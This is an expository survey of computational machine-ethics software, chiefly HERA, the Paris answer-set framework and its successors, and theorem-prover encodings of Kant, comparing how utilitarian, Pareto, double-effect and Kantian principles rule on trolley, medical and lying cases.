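The utilitarian principle forbids everything that the Pareto principle forbids. If one option dominates another, it has all the same good consequences, no additional bad ones and at least one improvement, so its total must be higher. When the two principles disagree, the Pareto principle permits an option with a lower total because that option is better in some respect, as with refraining in the trolley and lying cases. The utilitarian principle forbids that option because it compares totals, in which a gain in one respect can make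 up for a loss in another.

Double effect can disagree with the utilitarian principle in both directions, because it judges an action largely on its own. The other options enter only through the but-for test, which looks at what would have happened without the action. Another of the 2017 examples shows the pattern. In a puzzle that Lindner and colleagues take from Stuart Armstrong, a robot can either kill three people or bake them a cake, and it does not know which of these humans value. For each possible set of values, the modules give these verdicts:

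| Utilities | Utilitarian permits | Double effect permits | Pareto permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing −3, cake −1 | Baking | Neither | Both |
| Killing −3, cake +1 | Baking | Baking | Baking |
| Killing +3, cake −1 | Killing | Killing | Killing |
| Killing +3, cake +1 | Killing | Both | Both |

All three principles give the same verdict when one option is good and the other is bad. When both are bad, the utilitarian principle permits the lesser evil, while double effect permits neither because neither does any good. When both are good, double effect permits both, while the utilitarian principle forbids the lesser good, such as baking a cake that people would enjoy when something better is available.

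The first row also shows that double effect can forbid every option. The utilitarian and Pareto principles always permit at least one if there are finitely many options, because some option must have the highest total, and no other option can dominate it.

Double effect can also be too lenient because it judges an action on its own. Suppose the bystander in the trolley case has a third option, a brake that stops the trolley before it reaches anyone. Braking has a total of +6 and dominates throwing the switch, so both the utilitarian and the Pareto principle now forbid throwing the switch. Double effect still permits it, because the bystander intends to save the five, the one death is not a means to saving them, and the balance is still +4. Lindner and colleagues say the fifth condition requires "proportionally grave reasons" for accepting the harm. Many people would say that a bystander who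 could have used the brake has no such reasons, but the formula only adds up what the chosen action causes. Excluding needless harm would require a sixth condition that compares the action with its alternatives.

Double effect and the Pareto principle therefore also each permit some actions that the other forbids. Double effect is more lenient in the brake case. It is stricter in the lying case, because the Pareto principle ignores whether something bad serves as a means. Double effect is also stricter if the original trolley is heading for one person and the switch would send it towards five. The Pareto principle permits throwing the switch because this saves one person, but double effect forbids it because the balance is −4.

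If only the Pareto principle permits an option, the option is better than each alternative in some respect but has a lower total utility than at least one of them. If only double effect forbids an option, a user has to check HERA's record of which condition failed, because the objection may concern the act itself, the agent's intentions, the means or the balance of good and bad effects.

### The software and its present state

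According to *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, HERA's developers packaged the formulas for each principle as a class that users can load. The model checker also accepts other formulas in the same logical language, so users can test their own principles.

The University of Edinburgh slides describe two implementations, one in Python and one in Prolog, a logic programming language. Users write models in YAML, a plain-text data format, and can run them in an interactive notebook. Tutorials cover models with utilities, Kantian models, action plans and explanations.

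The slides list seven principles:

- three deontological principles, which focus on the action, the agent's intention and the people affected (the last is Kant's ends principle);
- three principles classed as consequentialist, namely the utilitarian principle, do no harm, and do no instrumental harm;
- the principle of double effect, with four conditions instead of five because the two about intention form one.

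The list does not include the Pareto principle, although Lindner and colleagues defined it as one of three principles in 2017. The slides classify do-no-harm as consequentialist, even though it depends on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which many consequentialists reject.

The slides come from a University of Edinburgh course on case studies in AI ethics. In 2023/24, the course page, *CSAI*, listed the machine ethics software and tutorials as optional but "highly recommended" material. Students could model a rescue robot, or a man called Bob who gives Alice flowers only so that Celia will be happy to see Alice's delight. They could then try to implement Kant's examples of suicide and the false promise. A year later, the second machine ethics lecture was a paper discussion, and that week's materials included no HERA session.

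Development of the Python package stopped long before that. Its release history on piwheels' *ethics* page lists about 120 versions from 3 April 2017 to 4 October 2019, more than half of them from 2019. The last version is still the current one in 2026 on PyPI, the main public index for Python software, where the page *ethics 0.22.3* has no project description. The Prolog tool for action plans was last updated on 2 January 2021, according to GitHub's *HERA tool for ethical evaluation and explanation of action plans*.

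Felix Lindner, HERA's lead developer, moved from Freiburg to Ulm University in October 2019 and continued to publish on machine ethics and explainable AI until 2022. His Ulm staff page, *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Felix Lindner*, reports that he died on 23 April 2023 after a long illness. The Edinburgh slides still described the library as maintained on GitHub in 2024, but its last Python release was in October 2019. For practical purposes HERA is an unmaintained research prototype, and anyone who installs the package today should expect code written for the Python of seven years ago.

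## Kant's ends principle and its competing readings

HERA's utilitarian, Pareto and double effect principles do not distinguish between persons. In the trolley model, *five die* is a single variable with a utility and no link to the people on the track. That is enough for adding up good and bad, but Kant's ends principle concerns what an action does to each individual. Martin Mose Bentzen and Felix Lindner therefore extended the model in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*.

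A Kantian causal agency model keeps the actions, consequences and structural equations, and adds four things:

- background variables for facts outside the agent's control, such as a broken light bulb;
- a set of moral patients, the persons who count morally, including the agent;
- a set of goals for each action;
- an affect relation, which lists the events that affect a person and whether they do so for better (+) or worse (−).

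The Kantian model has no utilities. Its affect relation records only whether someone is affected for better or worse, not how much, so it can't distinguish a lost leg from a stubbed toe. The University of Edinburgh slides accordingly treat utility-based and Kantian models as two kinds with different components. Anyone who wants both a Kantian and a utilitarian verdict has to supply both sets of information. The definitions don't require the two sets to be consistent, so an event could have a utility of −1 and yet affect nobody for the worse.

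### Two readings of "means"

An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. For example, someone who presses a light switch in order to read treats themselves as an end.

Bentzen and Lindner found "treated as a means" harder to define and gave two definitions. As before, ⇝ means "is a but-for cause of".

- **Reading 1:** action a treats person p as a means if there is an event v such that a ⇝ v, v affects p, and v ⇝ g for some goal g.
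- **Reading 2:** action a treats person p as a means if there is an event v such that a ⇝ v and v affects p.

The event v can be the action itself, and its effect on the person can be good or bad. Under either reading, an action is permissible if and only if it treats no one as a means without also treating them as an end.

Reading 1 covers people whose treatment helps to bring about the goal, while Reading 2 covers everyone the action affects. Reading 2 therefore forbids everything that Reading 1 forbids, and sometimes more. Bentzen and Lindner think Reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean by using someone as a means, and Reading 2 is closer to what some expect of a Kantian. They leave the choice to the modeller. Only effects that the agent knows about count, so they say they are not using a reader as a means if their paper affects her without their knowledge.

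In Bentzen and Lindner's trolley model, pulling the lever saves persons 1 to 5 and kills person 6, and the goals are the five survivals. Under Reading 1, person 6 is not a means because, as in the double effect module, the death does not bring about the rescue, so pulling is permissible. Under Reading 2, person 6 is a means simply because pulling causes the death, and pulling is forbidden because no goal benefits person 6. Bentzen and Lindner note that both readings permit refraining. A bystander who follows Reading 2 must let the five die, and would have to do the same if there were a million people on the main track.

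Rautenbach and Keet's Kantian analysis also forbade diverting the train but, unlike Reading 1, it counted the worker as a means to the rescue. Reading 1 has some philosophical support on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes a pilot who bombs enemy combatants and foresees that bystanders will be harmed. On one account, the pilot does not use the bystanders because he does not intentionally do anything to them.

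However, the permission under Reading 1 depends on where the modeller attaches the harm. The trolley model attaches it to person 6's failure to survive. If the modeller attached it to *pull* instead, person 6 would be a means under Reading 1 as well, because pulling would affect person 6 and bring about the goals. Bentzen and Lindner attach effects to actions in other models, including those for suicide and the false promise, but they give no rule for when to do so.

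Reading 1 can also be too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry imagines an usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony. Some would say that the usher treats the spectator as an obstacle and does not use her. Under Reading 1, the spectator still counts as a means, because the push affects her and lets the usher reach the child. Reading 1 therefore forbids the push, since none of the usher's goals benefits the spectator.

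The next table applies the definitions to the cases in the paper.

| Action | Person at issue | A means? | An end? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | Person 6 | Reading 2 only | No | Depends on the reading |
| Give flowers | Alice | Both readings | No | Forbidden |
| Amputate to survive | Bob | Both readings | Yes | Permissible |
| Commit suicide | Bob | Both readings | No | Forbidden |
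| Make a false promise | Alice | Both readings | No | Forbidden |
| Let someone drown | Alice | Neither reading | No | Permissible |

### Flowers, amputation and a lie

In the flowers case, Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will make Celia happy. The equations are *Alice happy* := *give flowers* and *Celia happy* := *Alice happy*, and the only goal is *Celia happy*. Alice's happiness affects her and brings about the goal, so she is a means. The goal does not benefit her, so she is not an end, and the module forbids the gift. The utilitarian and double effect principles permit it because everyone benefits and no harm occurs. If Bob also makes Alice's happiness a goal, the same gift becomes permissible.

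Bentzen and Lindner accept that this reading is demanding, since it allows a passenger to take a taxi only if the driver's earnings are among the passenger's goals. Most Kantians require less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, a passenger respects the driver by acting in a way the driver could agree to, for instance by paying the agreed price. On that view, Bob could probably give Alice the flowers too, provided he does not deceive her about why.

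In the amputation case, Bob has his leg amputated to survive. He is a means because the amputation affects him negatively and brings about the goal, but he is also an end because the goal benefits him. Here, by contrast, the ends principle permits the amputation, whereas a strict double effect principle forbids it. The amputation would break the requirement that the act itself is not bad if the modeller attached the harm to the act, or the ban on bad means if the modeller attached it to the loss of the leg.

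By the same reasoning, the module permits the care robot's lie, though Bentzen and Lindner do not discuss this. The false belief affects Mr Smith negatively and brings about his health, so he is a means. He is also an end, because his health is the goal and it benefits him. Kant is unlikely to have agreed, since he would not allow a lie even to a murderer.

HERA departs from Kant by testing whether an action benefits a person instead of whether that person could agree to it. In Kant's passage on false promises, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the victim "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him". Mr Smith cannot agree to the robot's deception either, because it would stop working if he knew. The model has no variable for consent, so the module would also permit a surgeon to amputate Bob's leg against his will.

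A module based on consent would also have difficulties. On Onora O'Neill's account, you use someone merely as a means if they cannot consent to that use. This seems to make it wrong for a passer-by to resuscitate an unconscious jogger. Philosophers have proposed revisions, and the entry gives objections to each. It concludes that "using someone merely as a means" may cover a set of overlapping concepts rather than a single one.

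### Suicide and the false promise

Bob wants to kill himself because he is in great pain. In the model, his death is the goal and the act affects him, which makes him a means whether the effect is positive or negative. He is not an end because, Bentzen and Lindner argue, someone who has been destroyed cannot benefit from it.

The verdict depends entirely on this argument. If the modeller wrote that death relieves Bob's pain, that this relief is the goal and that it affects him positively, the module would permit the suicide. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects that the verdicts rest on an informal and subjective notion of how events affect people. The suicide case supports this objection, because the modeller settles the disputed moral question by filling in the affect relation before the module runs.

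In the false promise example, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice with the goal of keeping the money forever. Borrowing affects her negatively and brings about the goal, so Bob treats her as a means. The goal also harms her, so he violates both conditions for treating her as an end. The verdict matches Kant's, but the model contains no promise or deception. A model of Bob stealing the money would look the same apart from the name of the action.

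### Duties to help

Kant distinguished strict duties, such as not making false promises, from wide duties, such as helping others and developing one's talents. The permissibility rule handles wide duties badly. Suppose Alice is drowning and Bob, who could rescue her, does nothing. He is not using her, so both readings permit this.

Bentzen and Lindner respond by adding a rule, the meritorious principle. Among the permissible actions, the agent must choose one whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice has a goal that benefits one person, while refraining has no goal, so Bob must rescue her.

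The verdict changes if Bob refrains for a reason. Suppose he stays on the bank to enjoy his free time. That goal benefits Bob, who is one of the moral patients, so each action now has a goal that benefits one person. The agent may choose either action in a tie, so Bob may let Alice drown. The rule depends only on how many people benefit, because the model has no numbers for how much is at stake for each of them.

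In the trolley case, the additional rule widens the gap between the two readings so that they require opposite actions, although both agents follow Kant's ends principle as HERA encodes it. Under Reading 1, both options are permissible, and the bystander must pull the lever because the goals of pulling it benefit five people. Under Reading 2, pulling the lever is excluded before the number of people who benefit is considered, so the bystander must refrain.

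The meritorious principle also leaves less freedom than Kant did, because it requires choosing the most widely beneficial goal on every occasion. Kant's wide duty to help others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, requires people to do so only sometimes and to some extent.

Bentzen and Lindner acknowledge that they cannot handle Kant's example of wasted talent. Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. He uses nobody, and both goals benefit him, so the meritorious principle gives a tie. Adding an audience that would enjoy his art would break the tie for the wrong reason, because Kant regarded this as a duty to oneself. The difficulty comes from HERA's definition of an end as someone who gains something from a goal. For Kant, humanity limits what people may do, and they should cultivate it.

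### The universal law in a theorem prover

Kant's other main formula, the universal law, has been the basis of different programs. It tests a maxim, the principle on which someone acts. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, encoded it in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs and can find some of them automatically. A maxim in this system has three parts, for example "when short of cash (circumstances), falsely promise to repay a loan (act) to get easy money (goal)". The test works as follows:

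1. A person wills a maxim if they perform the act whenever the circumstances hold.
2. The maxim is effective for that person if the goal comes about exactly when they will it.
3. If the maxim would not be effective once everyone willed it, it is prohibited.

Singh added this rule as an axiom to an existing logic of obligation. The axiom led to a contradiction until Singh excluded maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as the maxim "When eating breakfast, I will eat breakfast."

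This formula also has competing readings. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if nobody could act on it once everyone did. This rules out false promises, because the practice of promising would disappear, but it does not easily rule out a mother killing her crying children to get some sleep, since killing would still be possible. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a maxim fails if everyone adopting it would defeat its purpose. The mother's maxim fails this test because, if all mothers acted on it, she could not count on having survived her own childhood.

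Given the assumption that nobody believes a falsehood everyone tells, the program proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible, since a joke can amuse without being believed. Singh also ran eight tests of faithfulness to Kant. The system passed all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the logic without any Kantian axiom passed none. But Singh wrote the tests and used them to develop the system, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do on other cases.

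Olson uses Korsgaard's reading in a different logic and derives a duty to help. In the example, Karli's maxim is to make time for leisure by never helping anyone. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without ever getting help. If everyone adopted the maxim, nobody would help Karli and she would not be alive, but she has to be alive to will anything. The maxim is therefore impermissible, and Karli must help somebody at some point. This duty is stronger than HERA's basic rule, which permits not helping, but weaker than its additional rule.

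Both programs require judgement about the input. In Singh's system, a maxim that begins "when my name is John Doe" can pass although it should fail, because hardly anyone else meets the condition. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for this reason, but concedes that a murder described as destroying a collection of cells might pass. The background facts can also be doubtful. Olson's proof about false promises assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever makes false ones, so a single liar would make such promises useless.

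### One case, several Kantians

Programs that start from Kant's universal law can disagree even about his best-known example, the murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Ganascia's program requires you to tell the truth. Singh's permits a lie, following Korsgaard's argument that the murderer is concealing his purpose, so you are lying to a liar. The argument contributes less than it seems to, because its assumptions went unused. According to a comment in the proof, they were too weak to produce a prohibition.

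HERA's ends principle gives a third answer if the false belief counts as affecting the murderer. Misleading him brings about the rescue, so he is a means, and the lie is permissible only if the speaker also has a goal that benefits him. Bentzen and Lindner accept this kind of requirement for self-defence, where the defender's goals must include keeping the attacker out of jail.

Bentzen and Lindner did not claim to have found the correct interpretation of Kant, and switching from Reading 1 to Reading 2 within HERA's Kantian module can reverse the trolley verdict. The Paris framework has another version, a one-line Kantian rule. A verdict labelled "Kantian" is therefore incomplete without the formula, the reading and the program that produced it.

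## Separating what is good from what is right in a logic program

The Paris framework's one-line Kantian rule is the last step of a longer computation, which Berreby and colleagues divide among four models that run in sequence.

| Model | Input | Output | Ethical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action model | Starting facts, possible events, the agent's action | Event trace: what happens, and what is true, at each moment | None |
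| Causal model | Event trace | Causal trace: which events led to which | None |
| Model of the Good | Possible events, and rights or values with their weights | A weight for each event | What counts as good or bad |
| Model of the Right | Causal trace and, for some principles, the weights | A verdict on each action under each principle | What makes an action permissible |

Users can replace one model and keep the others to see how far a verdict depends on it. They can replace the definition of the Good, the principles or the rules of causation. Only the rules that run the simulation stay the same, because everything else builds on them. A simple prohibition, such as a ban on killing, needs no model of the Good. HERA separates facts from values less strictly, because its causal agency model contains both the utilities and the equations.

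HERA's model also does not represent time, whereas the action model represents it as a series of steps. The action model uses a version of the event calculus, a logic for working out how events change facts. The user lists the possible events with their preconditions and effects. An action occurs if its preconditions hold and the agent performs it. An automatic event, such as a patient's death after taking a drug, occurs as soon as its preconditions hold. Each available action has its own simulation, and all simulations start from the same situation.

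### Two principles in code

In answer set programming, the conclusion of a rule stands on the left, the sign `:-` means "if", and commas mean "and". Terms that begin with a capital letter are variables. Act utilitarianism takes two rules, shown here with longer names than in the original code:

```
impermissible(actUtilitarianism,A1) :-
    totalWeight(A1,N1), totalWeight(A2,N2), N1<N2.
permissible(actUtilitarianism,A) :-
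    action(A), not impermissible(actUtilitarianism,A).
```

The program treats an action as impermissible if another action has a greater total weight. It treats any action as permissible if it cannot show that the action is impermissible.

All eight principles in the framework permit actions by default. If a modeller forgets to record that an event is bad, the principles that rely on the model of the Good will not count it against any action.

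The Kantian principle has one rule for prohibition, again shown with longer names and without the terms for the simulation and the time:

```
impermissible(kant,A) :- action(A), leadsTo(A,E),
               involvesPeople(E), not aim(A,E).
```

This means that an action A is impermissible if it leads to an event E that involves people and is not an aim of A.

The rule requires every event that involves people to be an aim, whether or not anyone serves as a means. It resembles Reading 2 of HERA's ends principle, which covers everyone an action affects, but this requirement makes it stricter. A drug that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged would fail, because the program treats "left unchanged" as an event that involves people and no doctor aims at it.

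The rule is also too lenient. If an assassin's declared aim is the killing, and the killing is the only event that involves people, the rule permits it. HERA avoids this result by requiring that a goal benefit the person. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are only one of many possible translations of the philosophical principles.

### The eight principles

| Principle | Compares options? | Forbids an action if |
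|---|---|---|
| Least bad consequence | Yes | its worst consequence is worse than another action's worst consequence |
| Act utilitarianism | Yes | another action has a higher total weight |
| Rule utilitarianism | Only through a sum | the actions that fall under the same rule have a negative total weight |
| No purely detrimental actions | No | it has bad consequences and no good ones |
| Benefits versus costs | No | its total weight is negative |
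| Code of conduct | No | it leads to a killing |
| Kant's ends principle | No | it leads to an event that involves people and is not an aim |
| Double effect | No | it is bad in itself, one of its bad consequences leads to a good one, or its total weight is negative |

Rule utilitarianism is hard to classify. Berreby and colleagues group it with the principles that compare options and describe it as a search for the rule with the best consequences. But their code only checks whether a rule's total is below zero, so it never compares one rule with another. The other options affect the result only because their weights are included in the total.

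The double effect module has no list of intentions. Berreby and colleagues count a bad event as intended exactly when the agent uses it as a means. A doctor who secretly hopes that some patients will die therefore gets the same verdict as one who regrets the deaths. In HERA, the modeller can distinguish these doctors by recording what each intends.

### Three treatments

In the test case, a doctor has three experimental treatments for a serious disease. The table shows how each would affect 100 patients and gives its total weight under two definitions of the good.

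| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total for helpfulness | Total for the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Gamma cures 20 patients directly. The other 30 recover only because each receives an organ from one of the 30 patients whom Gamma kills.

In the first version of the case, the doctor defines the good by a single value, helpfulness. Curing a patient is helpful, killing one is the opposite, and leaving one unchanged is neither. Every patient has the same weight, so the total is the number cured minus the number killed. The doctor's aim is to cure, and all three treatments fall under one rule, giving "uncertain cures". The program returns these verdicts:

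| Good defined by helpfulness | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purely detrimental actions | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Least bad consequence | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Benefits versus costs | Forbidden | Permissible | Permissible |
| Act utilitarianism | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Rule utilitarianism | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
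| Code of conduct | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Kant's ends principle | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden |

Act utilitarianism permits only Gamma, which has the highest total. Double effect permits only Beta, because Alpha does more harm than good and Gamma uses deaths as a means to cures. (The printed code for double effect uses a label for the benefits-versus-costs principle that matches no module. As printed, the code would permit Alpha, so the published verdict assumes that the labels match.) Rule utilitarianism permits even Alpha, because the three treatments together total 20, with Beta and Gamma making up for Alpha's deficit.

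In the second version, the doctor defines the good by the right to life instead. Nothing else changes, but the verdicts do:

| Good defined by the right to life | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purely detrimental actions | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Least bad consequence | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Benefits versus costs | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
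| Act utilitarianism | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Rule utilitarianism | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Code of conduct | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Kant's ends principle | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden |

Act utilitarianism now permits only Alpha, the treatment with the lowest total in the first version. The cause is this rule in the model of the Good:

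```
good(E,X,M) :- effect(E,involves(X)),
               not effect(E,neg(M)), right(M).
```

An event is good with respect to a right if it involves people and does not violate that right. No event that involves people can be neutral, so leaving 65 patients unchanged counts as 65 units of good. Berreby and colleagues do not print the totals, but their code implies 60 for Alpha (15 + 65 − 20), 50 for Beta (30 + 45 − 25), and 40 for Gamma (50 + 20 − 30).

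Each survivor adds one point, whether cured or still ill, and each death subtracts one. The total is therefore 100 minus twice the number of deaths, so the treatment that kills the fewest people scores highest, and Gamma's 50 cures give it no advantage. Alpha now passes the benefits-versus-costs and double effect tests because its total is positive.

In the model, the doctor cannot choose to give no treatment. If that option were added, and it left all 100 patients unchanged, it would score 0 for helpfulness and Gamma would still rank first. Under the right to life, giving no treatment would score 100, higher than any of the treatments.

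### A revised definition of the good

*Cadre déclaratif modulaire d'évaluation d'actions selon différents principes éthiques*, the 2018 French journal version by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, withdrew the rule behind these totals. An event is no longer good merely because it violates no right. It has to restore the condition that a right protects, as curing someone restores their health, or prevent something bad.

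They did not rerun the right-to-life version of the medical case, but one can apply the new rule by hand. Cures and unchanged patients count for nothing because neither restores a life, so the totals for the three treatments are −20, −25 and −30. Act utilitarianism still picks Alpha, but the benefits-versus-costs and double-effect principles now forbid all three treatments. Adding an equally weighted right to health brings the totals back to −5, 5 and 20, and Gamma again has the highest total. The reversal therefore depends more on whether curing a patient counts than on the choice between values and rights.

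The 2018 version tests a different change, adding respect for the dead as a second value that every transplant violates. This lowers Gamma's total from 20 to −10, so act utilitarianism switches to Beta. But rule utilitarianism now forbids Beta, even though Beta itself has not changed. In this version Beta and Gamma fall under one rule and Alpha under another, and the combined total for Beta and Gamma drops from 25 to −5.

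Berreby and colleagues also narrowed the Kantian rule in 2018 so that only bad events count as involving people. The rule no longer forbids a treatment because it leaves a patient unchanged, but it still permits the assassin's action.

Some principles look for the best option, while others set a fixed standard. A search for the best option always leaves at least one action permissible, as with HERA's utilitarian principle. A fixed standard can rule out every action, as the Kantian principle and the ban on killing do for the three treatments. Some principles are also stricter versions of others. The benefits versus costs principle permits every action that double effect permits, and it never permits a purely detrimental one.

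Running many principles adds little computing time. The medical case took 1.8 seconds, of which 1.6 went into simulating the events and only 0.16 into the verdicts of all ten principles in the 2018 version. Running all four models as a single program took 14 seconds, because the solver has to check many combinations that the earlier steps would have ruled out.

### Causes from recorded effects

The 2017 causal model uses only what did happen, unlike HERA's but-for test. It links an event to a fact if the fact is one of the event's effects and then holds. It links a fact to an event if the fact is a precondition of the event and the event then occurs. Chains of these links make up the causal trace. Double effect forbids Gamma because one chain runs from the treatment through the deaths to the transplant cures.

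This approach would give a different result for the overloaded boat. Throwing the man overboard puts him in the sea, which is a precondition of drowning, and he drowns. The throw is therefore a cause of his death, which it is not in HERA, so a ban on killing would forbid it.

The method has its own weaknesses. Read literally, the code makes an event a cause of facts that were already true, so pressing "on" when a lamp is already lit would count as causing the light. The trace also contains only events that occur, so the method cannot show that an action prevents harm, such as when diverting a trolley saves five people.

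The 2018 journal version therefore adds a relation for prevention. One event prevents a second event if three conditions are met: the first removes one of the second's preconditions, directly or through a chain; all the second's remaining preconditions hold at some later time; and the second never occurs. This brings back some reasoning about what might have happened, but the program works from the list of preconditions instead of rerunning the case without the action.

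Berreby and colleagues tested the relation on a trolley case with two possible actions, each of which saves five people. Throwing a switch kills two people on a side track, and pushing a man off a bridge kills only him. Act utilitarianism permits only the push, because it kills fewer people. Double effect permits only the switch, because the push uses the man's death to stop the trolley. The program does not assess doing nothing, which the model does not include as an action.

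*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) added tests that compare whole scenarios. One is close to HERA's but-for test and checks whether the outcome would still have happened if the agent had acted differently. The others check whether anything else could have led to the outcome, whether it could have been avoided if the agent had not produced it, and whether the agent made it unavoidable. The paper also extended the action model to record the actions that an agent chooses not to perform.

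### ACE and its successors

*ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), by Bourgne, Camilo Sarmiento and Ganascia, presents ACE (action, causality and ethics), the successor to the 2017 framework. ACE allows several agents and simultaneous events, represents omissions precisely, and assesses plans as well as single actions. It also specifies what information each ethical principle needs beyond the factual description of events.

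Simultaneous events make causation harder to determine. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, the group's 2022 paper, gives an example with two factories beside a lake. One makes loudspeakers and the other makes life-saving medicine. The medicine factory's treatment plant has broken down, so the waste from either factory is enough to leave a village without drinking water. If both start production at the same time, neither caused the harm by the but-for test, because the village would have lost its water with either one alone. The paper names HERA's publications among those that rely on this test.

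Sarmiento and co-authors instead formalise the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for liability cases. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together suffice for the outcome, and the set would no longer suffice without it. When both factories start together, each belongs to such a set, so both are causes. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, only that factory is a cause, because its waste has already done the harm. The 2022 action model also resolves the problem of the lamp that is already lit, because it records only effects that change something.

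Sarmiento and co-authors reject Halpern's wider definitions of cause because these may require imagining situations that the model's own equations rule out, and because they differ over which variables one may hold fixed. The researchers regard choosing those variables as similar to a policy decision, whereas they want the causal part of the program to be purely factual.

They also object to writing a death into the definition of an action. If pulling the lever has "kills one person" as a built-in effect, the program will treat the pull as bad in itself, much like shooting someone. They prefer to model the pull as moving the trolley and derive the death from causal rules. Comparing the situations before and after an action can also assign blame wrongly. If a hitman shot the person on the side track just before the trolley arrived, this method would attribute the death to the bystander who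 pulled the lever.

Other work by the group moves away from judging single actions. In *Modelling Integration of Responsible AI Values for Ethical Decision Making*, Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia rank recommendation systems by how well they adhere to a hierarchy of values. Sarmiento's doctoral project at SCAI, the Sorbonne's centre for artificial intelligence, aimed to combine consequences, obligations and conflicts between norms, and to test the result on real cases from areas such as health technology and autonomous cars.

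The newest program addresses the question Ganascia studied in 2007, whether one may lie to a murderer. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. The captors of Pablo, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, want to know where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. He first says that Ramon is in Madrid, which is false. He then says that Ramon is in the cemetery, which he also believes to be false, but Ramon happens to be there and the captors kill him.

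The program's causal rules take after structural equations and must not form loops, so this part now resembles HERA. The program runs the rules twice for each decision, once on Pablo's beliefs and once on the real situation. It then applies five principles:

| Principle | "Madrid" | "Cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian duties: never lie, never enable a killing | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Constant's exception for listeners who do not deserve the truth | Permissible | Permissible |
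| An exception if the truth would have worse consequences | Permissible | Permissible |
| Best expected consequences | Permissible if Pablo then escapes | Forbidden |
| Best actual consequences | Permissible | Forbidden |

The Kantian duties also rule out the answer Pablo believes to be true, because he expects it to get Ramon killed. In the program, he can stay silent, which violates neither duty under the published rules.

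The verdict on expected consequences depends on which options the program includes. If Icard and colleagues judge each statement by itself, both lies pass. When they add a possible escape while the captors search Madrid, only the Madrid lie followed by the escape passes, because Pablo expects no harm from it.

In another version, Pablo talks to a friend who is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. Constant's exception no longer applies, so the principle forbids the lie, but the exception based on consequences still permits it. Icard and colleagues produce this version by changing the facts but none of the rules. Their program makes it easier to attribute a disagreement to the theories than Ganascia's 2007 programs did, because those needed partly different descriptions of the case for different theories.

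The program treats anything Pablo does not believe as something he believes to be false. If he had no idea where Ramon was and guessed, the program would classify his answer as a lie.

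## Judging plans instead of single actions

A robot usually acts in sequences, and judging each step separately can rule out a good sequence. Suppose a rescue robot has to break a window to reach an unconscious person. The broken window counts −1 and the person's safety +10. Breaking the window doesn't by itself make the person safe, so a utilitarian module that judges each step by its immediate result rates it worse than doing nothing and forbids it. The robot then never reaches the person, even though the whole plan totals +9.

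In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel use this problem of early losses to argue for judging whole plans. They apply HERA's approach to automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. A journal version, *Evaluation of the moral permissibility of action plans*, followed in 2020.

### The planning model

The model has five parts:

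- **Facts.** A fact is a variable with a value, such as *lever = left*. A state gives every variable one value.
- **Actions.** An action has preconditions and effects, and the effects can depend on the state. Pulling the lever moves it to whichever side it is not on.
- **Timed events.** These happen by themselves at fixed times if their preconditions hold. In the trolley case, the trolley first moves onto the track that the lever selects and then hits whoever is there.
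- **A goal.** This is a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the starting state and that makes the goal true.
- **Utilities.** Every action and every fact has a number.

Effects and timed events replace HERA's structural equations, and the goal replaces the intentions behind each action. A plan's value is the sum of the utilities of all facts in its final state, so harm along the way counts only if the modeller adds a fact that records it and remains true until the end.

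### Six principles for plans

Some of these principles depend on what would have happened if the agent had skipped part of the plan. If skipping one action makes a later one impossible, the program skips the later one too and continues.

- The **deontological principle** permits a plan if none of its actions has a negative utility.
- The **utilitarian principle** permits a plan if no other final state that the agent could reach has a higher utility.
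- The **do-no-harm principle** permits a plan if every bad fact in its final state would still hold after skipping any selection of the plan's actions.
- The **Asimovian principle**, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, permits a plan if no alternative would avoid any of the bad facts in its final state.
- The **do-no-instrumental-harm principle** permits a plan if no bad fact in its final state is a means to part of the goal.
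- The **principle of double effect** permits a plan if the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm principles both permit it, the goal contains something good and nothing bad, and the final state has a positive utility.

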